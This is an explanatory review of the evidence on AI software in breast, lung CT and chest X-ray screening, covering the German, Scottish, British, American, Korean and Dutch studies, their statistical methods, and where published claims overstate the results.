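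Vara MG is a mammogram viewer with two AI features. The first labels examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if they are very unlikely to show cancer. The second, a "safety net", alerts the radiologist after they judge a mammogram unsuspicious if the AI has scored it as highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist then changes the decision or rejects the alert. The developers set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would get the normal label and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. Radiologists see no AI output for the rest. Unlike Google's system, Vara's uses earlier mammograms when they are available.

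The software showed the alert for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, recalled 541 and found cancer in 204. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher share than with older computer-aided detection. Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the benefit when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, because the alert depends on one radiologist's decision and the other may have flagged the same mammogram. It will take years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

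### How radiologists' choices distorted the comparison

The radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one for each mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers had used Vara's viewer. This gave 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

During the study, the team learned from radiologists that the AI's label sometimes influenced which software they used. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. They did this because, for part of the study, Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and marks made in one program did not display properly in another during the consensus conference. This shifted difficult cases, and therefore cancers, into the control group, so even software with no effect would have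 seemed to lower both the detection rate and the recall rate.

The team abandoned its original analysis and used simulations to find a method that could correct the bias. It chose overlap weighting, which starts from a propensity score, the estimated probability that an examination would be read with AI. The score depended on the examination's label and on which radiologists read it. Each examination in the AI and control groups is then weighted in proportion to its estimated probability of being in the other group.

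If a pair of radiologists reads 100 mammograms labelled normal, 90 with AI and 10 without, each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 a weight of 0.9, so the AI and non-AI groups each total 9. A pair that uses AI for half of its 100 mammograms adds 25 to each group, and a pair that always uses it adds nothing. The comparison therefore relies mostly on radiologists who read mammograms both with and without AI.

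The table shows how much the adjustment affects the rates. Eisemann and colleagues give the unadjusted and fully adjusted rates. The row that adjusts only for the label is calculated from their published counts by giving both groups the same share of normal labels.

| | Cancers per 1,000, AI | Cancers per 1,000, control | Recalls per 1,000, AI | Recalls per 1,000, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
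| Adjusted for the label only | 6.9 | 5.6 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Adjusted for the label and the readers | 6.7 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The AI group has the higher detection rate in every row, and the fully adjusted gain is 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The finding that AI achieved this without raising recalls is less certain, because it depends on the adjustment for the radiologists reading the mammograms being right. Recalls were clearly higher with AI before that adjustment. The difference then disappeared, probably because the radiologists who used AI most would have recalled more women anyway.

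Weighting can balance only the variables the researchers put into the model, so it cannot correct for a radiologist who noticed something odd in a mammogram and changed viewers. The label is also crude, because the 43% of examinations without it range from slightly doubtful to obvious cancers. Among these, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. The AI group may therefore have contained slightly more cancers, which would make the software look better than it was.

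Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, and the gain remained 17.6%. A placebo analysis, in which no effect should appear, gave a difference of 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it could not exclude a bias of several per cent. The study is good evidence that AI support did not reduce detection, but weaker evidence about the size of the gain.

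In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and made up more than half of the gain in detection. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance, and the fastest-growing invasive ones fell from 0.8 to 0.6. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in the German results than in the Swedish trial of Transpara, where most of the extra cancers were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check interval cancers and later screening rounds after two to three years.

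Both radiologists still read every mammogram, so the study did not reduce the number of readings. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations the AI labelled normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, with almost the same gain in detection. Radiologists had found only 45 cancers among the 262,055 women with that label, about one in 5,800. But that count leaves out cancers the radiologists also missed, and more than half of all women would have had no human reader.

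### The Scottish evaluation

The GEMINI study tested Mia, a program made by the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies, at the NHS Grampian screening service in Aberdeen. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17,421 women attended between February and October 2023. The images of 4,992 women (29%) never reached the AI, because an old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The AI, which accepted only examinations with exactly four standard views, excluded another 1,260 women, 10.4% of those whose images it received. After a few other exclusions, 10,889 women remained.

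The IT fault probably did not bias the results, since human readers found cancer at almost the same rate in the women it affected (10.2 per 1,000) and in the others (10.3). But it reduced the benefit. The AI led to 11 extra cancer diagnoses, which is 1.0 per 1,000 women evaluated but only 0.6 per 1,000 who attended. A hospital can fix a coding error, but women whose images the software cannot handle will still need two human readers.

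The AI was used live in only one way, as an extra check after routine reading. Two people read each mammogram as usual, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them saw the AI's output. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas outlined. This happened for 1,345 women. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, 7 of them invasive, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. The third reader had already dismissed four of the 11.

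The extra review took at most 30 seconds in 63% of cases. Reviewers made more than half of the dismissals because earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Mia does not use earlier images, and de Vries and colleagues suggest that adding them would reduce this work. A review that comes after the normal decision can only increase the number of cancers found, so the live test mainly measured how many recalls and how much labour it took to find the extra ones.

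The team also used the stored AI results to simulate ways of saving labour. In "triage negatives", the AI replaced the second reader when it and the first reader both saw no need for recall. In "triage", the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed, including on a recall. The team assessed 17 workflows: two with only the extra review, five with only triage and ten with both. The table compares four of them with routine double reading.

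| | Cancers detected | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Triage negatives (simulated) | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Triage, strictest threshold (simulated) | one fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Extra review plus triage negatives (part live, part simulated) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The combination was the main workflow, chosen before the study began. Its recall rate is almost unchanged because the extra review added 55 recalls, and the omitted second readings alone would have added about 59. None of those 59 women had a cancer that screening found.

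The 31% saving is based on one person doing the extra review. In the live test two or three did, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%. The simulation also assumes that first readers would work just as carefully knowing that software was the only check on most of their decisions. The team tested superiority at a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several workflows, which is a fairly lenient standard. Interval cancers will take three years to appear, so nobody yet knows whether the senior readers dismissed any cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

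Kheiron had advised recalibrating the AI's thresholds, as Google's team later had to do in London, but time constraints and governance rules prevented it. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier test on archived images from the same centre. The centre also paused changes to its mammography machines during the study, which a permanent service could not do indefinitely.

### Why double reading gives AI an easier start

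In a double-reading programme, AI can take over one of the two readings. If the software misses a cancer, a human reader has still looked at the image, and if it raises a false alarm, the existing arbitration can reject it. The software only has to be about as good as a second reader for the programme to do without a large share of its human readings.

American clinics have no second reader to replace, so the AI has to make the one radiologist more accurate or faster. Computer-aided detection had the same problem. The 1,345 extra reviews in Aberdeen added 6% to the work of double reading. The same number would add about 12% to single reading, and an American clinic would have no second reading to drop in exchange.

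AI could improve cancer detection more in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, because one reader misses more cancers than two. American radiologists also recall more women than European ones do, so there are more false alarms to prevent. But the German study gives little sign that an AI label of "normal" prevents them. Among women attending for the first time, whose recall rate was close to the American one, 9.5% were recalled with AI and 9.7% without it.

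Some American clinics already use AI, but the prospective studies that Eisemann, de Vries and their colleagues cite come from Sweden, Denmark and Hungary. The most direct American test is PRISM, a randomised trial announced in 2025 and led by UCLA and UC Davis. It compares radiologists' readings with and without Transpara.

### The EDITH trial

Britain's large trial is called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). When the government announced it in 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would start in April with five AI platforms. Recruitment began in November 2026 in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites, with four companies taking part, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a summary of BBC reporting in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The trial's ISRCTN registration,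 *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women but does not name the products.

Each centre is randomly assigned a product and runs all three arms. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one arm, so radiologists cannot choose which mammograms they read with AI, whereas in Germany they could.

| Arm | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
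| Control | Two human readers |
| AI as second reader | One human reader, then the AI |
| AI triage | The AI first, then one human reader if the likelihood of cancer is low and two if it is high |

Readers in the triage arm know the AI's assessment, as in the Swedish trial of Transpara. People arbitrate disagreements in every arm, and in the triage arm they also arbitrate every mammogram with a very high score. According to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each centre starts with a short period in which two people read as usual and may also consider the AI's result, so that staff can get used to it.

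The main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from the Swedish trial. They will accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000 women (0.2 percentage points), a far stricter limit than the 5-point margin on specificity in Google's studies. Women whose images the AI cannot read stay in the analysis of their assigned arm, so the results will include such failures, which GEMINI left out. Towards the end, the team will also run the competing products on the trial's mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine.

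The trial's ISRCTN entry lists interval cancers as a secondary outcome. With about 220,000 women in each arm, the trial is four times as large as the Swedish one. If interval cancers are as common as in the five NHS services Google studied, about 2.9 per 1,000 women over three years, each AI arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of about 15%. This estimate ignores the grouping of women by clinic day, which lowers the chance somewhat. The trial could still fail to confirm a reduction of 12%, the Swedish figure.

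Recruitment is due to end in November 2028. The researchers plan to analyse detection and recall when the funded study ends in July 2029. The final analysis has to wait until every woman has had another screen or more than three years of follow-up, and the last women to join will not reach that point until the end of 2031 at the earliest. These dates may be pushed back, because the first women joined about six months later than planned at registration. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

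## Google's lung cancer model for chest CT

About seven months before its mammography paper, Google published a deep-learning system that estimates the risk of lung cancer from a chest CT scan. Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning*, reported that it outperformed six radiologists when they saw only one scan, and matched them when they could also see an earlier one. In later laboratory tests, a newer version helped radiologists clear more healthy people, though by a smaller margin than the 2019 figures had suggested. The best prospective evidence so far is less encouraging, and comes from another company's software.

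### How lung screening works

Lung cancer screening uses low-dose CT, which involves less radiation than a standard scan. In the United States, doctors offer it every year to older people who have smoked heavily. Ardila and colleagues cite trials in which screening cut deaths from lung cancer by 20–43%.

The radiologist looks for nodules, small round growths that are common in smokers' lungs and usually harmless. American radiologists sort their findings with Lung-RADS, a scheme from the American College of Radiology that recommends a next step for each category. The table simplifies its version 1.1 rules for a solid nodule on a person's first scan.

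| Category | Finding | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No nodule, or a plainly harmless one | Next yearly scan |
| 2 | Under 6 mm | Next yearly scan |
| 3 | 6 mm to under 8 mm | Another scan in 6 months |
| 4A | 8 mm to under 15 mm | Another scan in 3 months |
| 4B | 15 mm or more | Further imaging or a biopsy |

Categories 3 and 4 count as a positive screen. On later scans, a new nodule gets a higher category than one of the same size on a first scan, and a category 3 or 4 nodule that is unchanged for at least three months drops to category 2.

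Growth is a strong sign of cancer and hard to judge by eye. In the Dutch–Belgian screening trial NELSON, 9.2% of scans were indeterminate (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*). People with indeterminate scans had another scan three months later so that radiologists could calculate the nodule's doubling time, t × ln 2 ÷ ln(V₂ ÷ V₁), where t is the time between the scans and V₁ and V₂ are the nodule's volumes on the first and second scans.

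If a nodule grows from 100 to 160 cubic millimetres in 90 days, its doubling time is about 133 days, far below NELSON's 400-day limit for suspicion. But its diameter increases by only about a millimetre, from 5.8 to 6.7 mm. A radiologist who saw only the later scan would put it in category 3, "probably benign".

### How Google's model reads a scan

A 6 mm nodule takes up about one part in 40,000 of the volume of a five-litre pair of lungs. Software has to find it in hundreds of CT slices and then judge whether it is cancer. Google divided this work among three networks, according to Ridley's report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, *Google AI accurately assesses CT lung screening scans*.

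The whole-volume network processes the entire scan. It works like the image classifiers used for mammograms, except that its filters are small cubes that slide through the scan. Google trained it on scans from people whose cancer a biopsy had confirmed, so it could learn from any part of the chest, including signs of general lung damage. The region detector searches for places that might be cancer, and it learned from additional labels that marked locations with boxes. The risk predictor combines the output of the other two networks to estimate cancer risk. It can also use the matching regions from an earlier scan, if there is one.

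Google trained the system to predict who would be diagnosed with cancer, rather than to reproduce radiologists' opinions. A program trained on biopsy results can in principle detect signs that radiologists overlook, instead of repeating their errors as programs trained on their opinions tend to do.

The scans came from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American trial that screened smokers and former smokers once a year for three years, starting in 2002. Google had 42,290 scans from 14,851 people, of whom 578 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within a year. The team used 70% of the people for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. An earlier conference paper, *Improving the specificity of lung cancer screening CT using deep learning* (Ardila, Choi and colleagues, 2018), described the split as random. The people in the test set were new to the system, but they came from the same trial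 as those in the training set.

### Results with and without earlier scans

On 6,716 test scans from the trial, the model's AUC was 0.944. The team also compared it with the trial's original readings by applying the Lung-RADS rules to the radiologists' recorded findings. For cancers diagnosed within a year, the model's sensitivity was 83.7% against 77.9% for the original readings, and its specificity was 95.0% against 90.1%. The test set had roughly 86 such cancers, so the gain in sensitivity amounts to about five people. The gain in specificity is better supported, since it would cut false alarms from about 650 to 330. The radiologists worked before Lung-RADS existed, so the comparison only estimates how they would have classified the scans.

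The main result came from two reader studies with six American radiologists, who had eight years' experience on average. In one, they saw a single scan with the person's clinical history. The model did better than all six, with a false-positive rate 11 percentage points lower and a false-negative rate 5 points lower. In the other, the radiologists could also see an earlier scan, and the model only matched them. Ridley's article attributes the 11-point and 5-point reductions to the study with earlier scans, which makes the result look much stronger than it was.

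The model clearly outperformed radiologists only in the study without earlier scans. Radiologists in that study lacked evidence they normally have at every screen after the first, including the growth or stability on which Lung-RADS bases many of its decisions. Someone screened annually for ten years has an earlier scan for comparison at nine of the ten screens, so the model's clear lead applies only to the first. In the three-year American trial, it would have applied to one screen in three.

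First screens are still important because false alarms are most common then, when nobody yet knows which of a person's nodules are old and stable. In a new programme, every participant is having a first screen. Google's mammography system later showed a similar pattern, performing best against human readers on women attending for the first time. The two lung studies probably used different mixes of cases, so the difference between their results does not measure exactly how much an earlier scan helps a radiologist.

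### Whether the claims were too strong

Later in 2019, two researchers who worked on lung-screening software argued that it was too strong to claim the model performed similarly to or better than radiologists. They called the model promising but thought it needed further validation. They also argued that screening programmes could use it only if their guidelines changed to accept recommendations from a proprietary "black box". Both researchers received funding and royalties from MeVis, a company that makes competing software.

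The paper's evidence supports much of the objection. The model outperformed the radiologists only when they had no earlier scan for comparison. The claim of similar performance is based on six readers, and most of the test scans came from the same trial as the training data.

Google tested the model at one other American hospital, on 1,139 scans. The paper originally gave 1,739, which *Author Correction* (Ardila, Kiraly and Bharadwaj) corrected. Only 27 of the scans were from people with cancer. The AUC was 0.96, and by the usual formula the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.91 almost to 1, so a collapse in performance at that hospital is unlikely. Performance at any particular threshold is much less certain, because with 27 cancers a measured sensitivity of 80% could be off by 15 points in either direction.

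The objection about guidelines was also valid in 2019, because Lung-RADS based each recommendation on a nodule's size, type and growth and did not provide a way to use a risk score from software. Google did not release the model, so outsiders could not check it. The company later declined to release its mammography system as well.

### Helping radiologists in the United States and Japan

Google's next study, *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a newer version of the system, with 13 networks and more training data, could help radiologists. It rates the whole scan at one of four levels, from no suspicion to highly suspicious, and circles and rates up to three regions. The results appear as extra images in the radiologist's usual viewer. Radiologists still apply their own country's guidelines, so these don't have to change, which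 removes one of the 2019 objections.

Six radiologists in each country read their own country's cases once with the AI and once without, at least a month apart. The cases came from 627 patients, 141 of whom had cancer. The researchers chose difficult cases, such as cancers that had looked harmless and harmless nodules that had led to biopsies. The radiologists could see earlier scans where these existed, while the AI used only the current one.

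| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 330 | 297 |
| Patients with cancer | 124 | 17 |
| Radiologists' AUC without AI | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Radiologists' AUC with AI | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity without AI | 67.3% | 98% |
| Sensitivity with AI | 67.5% | 100% |
| Specificity without AI | 57% | 23% |
| Specificity with AI | 63% | 30% |
| AUC of AI alone | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The radiologists' AUC rose by 0.023 in both countries, but only the American gain was statistically significant (p = 0.02, against 0.18 in Japan, where the study included few cancers). Specificity rose by 5.5 points in the United States and 6.7 in Japan, both clearly significant. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The headline result in 2019 was 11 points fewer false positives and 5 points fewer false negatives. With the AI as an assistant and earlier scans available, radiologists achieved about half of that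 reduction in false positives and no significant reduction in false negatives.

The 2024 cases were much harder, so the two studies are not directly comparable. The newer system's AUC was 0.75 on the American cases, compared with 0.944 for the older system on ordinary scans from the trial. Even so, on the American cases the AI alone ranked patients better than every American radiologist in the study working without it, so radiologists lost some of its accuracy when they combined its output with their own judgement.

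In Japan, the AI alone did worse than most of the radiologists. Kiraly and colleagues had trained it only on North American scans, and the Japanese set had scanner settings absent from the training data, younger patients and more part-solid nodules, which are harder to classify. The radiologists still performed better with the AI, possibly because it was good at picking out the most suspicious cases. Its top category caught 47.1% of the cancers at a specificity of 98.9%, compared with 38.2% at 98.5% for the radiologists' own top category. With only 17 cancers, that difference is one or two patients. The Japanese radiologists also read each case about 14 seconds faster with the AI.

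Kiraly and Pilgrim (2024) wrote in a Google blog post, *Computer-aided diagnosis for lung cancer screening*, that the system might spare one in every 15–20 people screened an unnecessary follow-up. That figure comes from the specificity gains of 5–7 points on the difficult cases. When Kiraly and colleagues reweighted the cases from the American trial to match its real mix of patients, the gain fell to 3.4 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 6.3), with specificity rising from 83% to 86%. At that rate, about one person in 30 would avoid an unnecessary follow-up, which is still a useful gain if it holds in a clinic.

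Google licensed the models to DeepHealth, an American company owned by the imaging chain RadNet, and to Apollo, an Indian hospital group. DeepHealth's product, DeepHealth Lung, began as separate software called Veye Lung Nodules. In a retrospective study of 39,323 chest CT scans, radiologists using that product cut their reporting time by nearly 15%, according to Hall (2026), in *Study*. This result is not evidence about the accuracy of Google's system.

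### Similar models outside the American trial

Researchers outside Google could not test its model, but they could test others trained on data from the same trial. In *No winners*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran eight prediction models on nine groups of patients. Two were simple formulas based on factors such as age, smoking and nodule size, and the rest were mostly deep-learning systems. Some patients were in screening programmes, while others had a nodule that doctors had found by chance or considered suspicious enough for a biopsy.

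No model was best in every group of patients. Sybil, a publicly available model that estimates risk from a single scan, had an AUC of 0.881 on people from the American trial and 0.779 at another screening site. On nodules that had gone to biopsy, the models that could be tested had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.62. Selection partly explains these low scores, because doctors had already removed the easy cases. But a better estimate would be most useful for these patients, since it could spare them an invasive procedure.

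Models that used earlier scans, or combined the image with clinical data, performed better across the groups. This is consistent with Google's 2019 reader studies, in which radiologists matched the model when they had an earlier scan. Google's 2019 paper used one external validation set. In RSNA's *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, Li concluded that one is not enough, and that a model needs testing at several institutions and in different clinical settings.

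A model can also fail when the screened population changes. The National Lung Screening Trial enrolled only heavy smokers. *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk* (2025) tested Sybil on Asian patients. Among those who had never smoked or smoked little, Sybil's AUC was 0.89 for cancers already visible on the scan but 0.56 for future ones, barely better than guessing.

A European test was more favourable. In *External test of a deep learning algorithm*, Noa Antonissen of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and colleagues reported on a model they had trained on data from the American trial and tested on first scans from Danish, Italian and Dutch–Belgian screening trials. The 4,146 participants had 7,614 harmless nodules and 180 cancerous ones. The team compared the model with PanCan, an established formula that estimates cancer risk from features of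 the patient and the nodule.

| Nodules tested | Deep-learning model, AUC | PanCan, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All, cancer within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All, cancer within 2 years | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 5–15 mm, cancer within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5–15 mm, cancer within 2 years | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cancers matched with harmless nodules of similar size | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Across all nodules, the model had little advantage over the PanCan formula, because size alone separates most cancers from the many tiny harmless spots. Its advantage grew as size became less informative. At a threshold that caught every cancer diagnosed within a year, it put 68.1% of the harmless cases at low risk, compared with 47.4% for PanCan. That threshold was fitted to these particular cancers, so a clinic that set it in advance could miss some. The model carried over to other countries, but the test compared it only with the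 formula, not with radiologists.

The comparison with radiologists came in 2026 from LUNA25, a competition led by Colin Jacobs, one of the two critics of Google's claims in 2019. Teams developed their programs on scans from the American trial, and the organisers tested them on nodules of 5–15 mm from the three European trials. Peeters, Obreja and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* that the best program had an AUC of 0.78 on 300 nodules, against an average of 0.70 for 65 radiologists. At the same specificity as the radiologists, it caught 12% more of the cancers. According to Radboudumc's *AI and radiologists benchmarked for malignancy risk stratification of lung nodules* (2026), the program scored higher than 62 of the 65 radiologists.

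LUNA25 provides much stronger evidence than Google had in 2019, because it had eleven times as many readers and used images from other countries. But the organisers picked the winner by its score on the European nodules and then compared it with radiologists on a subset of the same nodules, which probably overstates its performance a little. All the scans were first scans, so LUNA25 supports the 2019 finding that the AI beat radiologists when no earlier scan was available, but gives no evidence about the yearly scans that follow.

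### Prospective evidence

A randomised trial in Seoul tested AI assistance in routine practice. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues assigned 911 people attending a health check between May and September 2025 to have their scans read with or without AI. The software, from the Korean company Coreline Soft, finds, classifies and measures nodules. One of ten chest radiologists read each scan.

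| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 447 | 464 |
| Reading time per scan | 187 seconds | 172 seconds |
| Scans with any nodule reported | 52.9% | 32.6% |
| Scans in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| Follow-up scan recommended | 15.3% | 7.4% |
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 0 | 0 |

The AI saved no time, and it doubled the rate of follow-up recommendations. Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer in about seven months, so every positive screen appears to have been a false alarm, though some of the extra nodules may still turn out to be cancer. The participants had chosen to have a check-up and were not selected for heavy smoking, so cancer was probably rarer among them than in a screening programme.

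These results are the opposite of those in Google's 2024 study, in which AI help reduced false positives. They agree with the review by Geppert and colleagues, which covered 11 studies of six commercial products, all at high risk of bias. In those studies, AI help raised sensitivity for cancerous nodules by 3 to 15 percentage points and lowered specificity by 6 to 8. Geppert and colleagues calculated that, per million people screened, AI help would lead to 150 to 750 more people having their cancer detected and 59,700 to 79,600 more having unnecessary follow-up scans. Even on the most favourable figures, about 80 people would be followed up needlessly for each extra cancer detected.

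The purpose of the software probably explains part of the difference. A program that finds and measures nodules gives the radiologist more findings, and guidelines require follow-up for many of them. Google's system estimates whether a nodule is cancer, so a low estimate can also reassure a radiologist about one that looks worrying. The settings also differed, since Google's radiologists read selected cases in an experiment while the Korean radiologists were making decisions about patients. Only a prospective trial of a risk model could show which explanation matters more.

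Some studies now under way may help. A trial in Guangzhou, listed in Veeva's *Comparing AI vs Human Reading for Lung Cancer Screening*, is comparing AI-assisted with manual reading in 7,294 people. Another randomised trial, listed by Syfrah, is due to enrol 1,120 people and record deaths as well as diagnoses. If 0.5% of them had cancer at a first scan, the rate Geppert and colleagues assumed, that would be about six people, too few to show any effect on deaths. Researchers in Chicago plan a non-randomised prospective study of Sybil in about 2,500 people, according to FindATrial's *Precision lung cancer screening using AI risk scores and blood biomarkers*.

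## Chest X-rays: general reading and tuberculosis

Doctors order more than two billion chest X-rays a year, according to *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*. The image is flat, so ribs, heart and lungs overlap. The doctor who ordered it usually wants to know about anything abnormal, whereas a lung screening scan is mainly a search for one disease. In 2019, teams that included Lunit and Google staff reported deep-learning systems that read chest X-rays as well as radiologists or better. Later tests on ordinary hospital patients were less favourable, although a Korean randomised trial found that AI helped radiologists detect more lung nodules. The technology went furthest in tuberculosis, where the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted in 2021 that software could replace a human reader.

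### Who decides what an X-ray shows

A chest X-ray can show pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, a broken rib and an enlarged heart all at once, and some of these may be old or harmless. Researchers have to define each finding separately, whereas in a mammography study they only need to establish whether each woman had cancer. A system that detects one finding on a chest X-ray well may be poor at detecting another.

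Most findings on chest X-rays never lead to a biopsy. A CT scan can often settle what an X-ray shows, but only some patients have one. Many studies therefore treat the opinion of other radiologists as the correct answer.

The cheapest way to collect radiologists' opinions is to run a program that extracts them from written reports. This can label hundreds of thousands of images, but some labels will be wrong. The program may misread "no sign of pneumothorax" as a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and a radiologist may not mention a scar that the patient's doctor already knows about. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, was labelled this way. Shravya Shetty of Google called its labels "noisy" in an announcement from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Mislabelled images were also a problem for the COVID-19 models that researchers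 built from X-rays in 2020.

Researchers usually ask several radiologists to label each test image. Suppose that one of three notices a faint nodule behind the heart. If the majority decides, as in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, the image is labeled as having no nodule, and an AI that flags it is marked as giving a false positive. If the three discuss the image, the one who saw the nodule can point it out to the others.

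Some studies use the radiologists' original reports as the reference standard. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* did this, comparing a product called ChestEye with the reports of chest specialists in São Paulo. The software could at best match the specialists, because anything it found that they had missed counted as an error.

### Lunit's system and four diseases

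Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm*, described a program that separates normal chest X-rays from those showing lung cancer, active tuberculosis, pneumonia or pneumothorax. Lunit employees were among the paper's authors. The team developed the program with 89,834 X-rays from one hospital, after radiologists had checked every image. They removed 3,260 "normal" X-rays that showed a significant abnormality, and 5,527 from patients with one of the diseases because nothing was visible. The exclusions made the labels more reliable but left out the patients whose disease is hardest to see.

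The team then tested the program on X-rays of 1,015 people from four Korean hospitals and a French centre. CT scans had confirmed what each X-ray showed, except for pneumothorax, and CT is a much firmer reference standard than a panel's opinion. The AUC was between 0.973 and 1.000 at every site.

A fixed threshold produced much less consistent results across sites. The team chose one that gave 95% sensitivity on images held back from the original hospital. Specificity at the five test sites was 100%, 94.0%, 88.0%, 63.3% and 56.6%. The lowest figure was from the French centre, where the software called about 43 of every 100 normal X-rays abnormal. Lunit's mammography program later had the same weakness.

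In the reader study, 15 doctors assessed about 200 of these X-rays, first alone and then with the AI's output, and could change their answers the second time.

| | AUC alone | AUC with AI | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doctors who were not radiologists | 0.814 | 0.904 | 69.9% | 83.5% | 90.1% | 92.4% |
| 5 general radiologists | 0.896 | 0.939 | 81.2% | 89.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
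| 5 chest radiologists | 0.932 | 0.958 | 87.6% | 92.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| AI | 0.983 | – | 91.3% | – | 100% | – |

The AI had a significantly higher AUC than 14 of the 15 doctors. But all the images came from the hospital that had supplied the training data, from a later period. That hospital was also the only site where the software raised no false alarms.

The task was also easier than clinical reading. Every X-ray was either normal or showed exactly one of the four diseases, so the software never had to tell pneumonia from heart failure or an old scar. The software "outperformed" radiologists, but this did not mean it made better diagnoses. When it had to identify which of the four diseases an abnormal X-ray showed, it was right 68.6% of the time overall and only 20.9% of the time for tuberculosis. Hwang and colleagues explain that cancer, tuberculosis and pneumonia often look alike on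 an X-ray.

Every group of doctors detected more disease with the AI's help, and the non-radiologists gained most. On one X-ray, all 15 doctors had missed a pneumonia. The AI marked the right spot, and seven of them then accepted the finding. The AI's score for that image was 0.371, above the team's lenient threshold (0.16) but below its strict one (0.46), so a hospital that chose the strict threshold to avoid false alarms would not have received the warning. In a later experiment with 140 radiologists, the benefit of AI help varied widely between individuals.

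### Google's system and the panel of three

*Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) presented Google's system at the end of 2019. The system was built to detect four findings: pneumothorax, nodule or mass, fracture, and airspace opacity (a hazy white area, often caused by pneumonia). The images came from ChestX-ray14 and from Apollo Hospitals, an Indian chain. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) reports that a program labelled more than 560,000 of the training images by reading their reports, and radiologists looked at about 37,000 others.

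Three radiologists reviewed each test X-ray and settled disagreements through anonymous online discussion, so that nobody would defer to a senior colleague. Steiner and Shetty report that the discussions often brought out difficult findings that only one of the three had noticed at first. Agreement reached 97%, according to HealthExec. Four other radiologists then read the same images, and the team scored both them and the AI against the panel's conclusions.

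The Apollo test set contained extra abnormal X-rays, so Majkowska and colleagues weighted the images, as Google's mammography team did with its American data.

| Finding | AUC, Apollo (weighted) | AUC, ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Fracture | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Nodule or mass | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The AUC for nodules was far lower on the Indian images, yet Steiner and Shetty describe the system as "radiologist-level" for all four findings in both data sets. This is possible because the radiologists' performance varied too. The four readers detected about 79% of the pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% of those in the Apollo images, so a system can match radiologists on difficult images and still miss many findings.

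In this study, the AI matched radiologists in the sense that it agreed with a panel of three radiologists about as well as four other radiologists did. The panel had no CT scans or biopsies to check against, so a nodule that nobody on the panel could see counted as absent, and the study could not measure what both the AI and the humans missed. Google released the panel's labels for 4,374 of the public images so that other researchers could test their systems against them.

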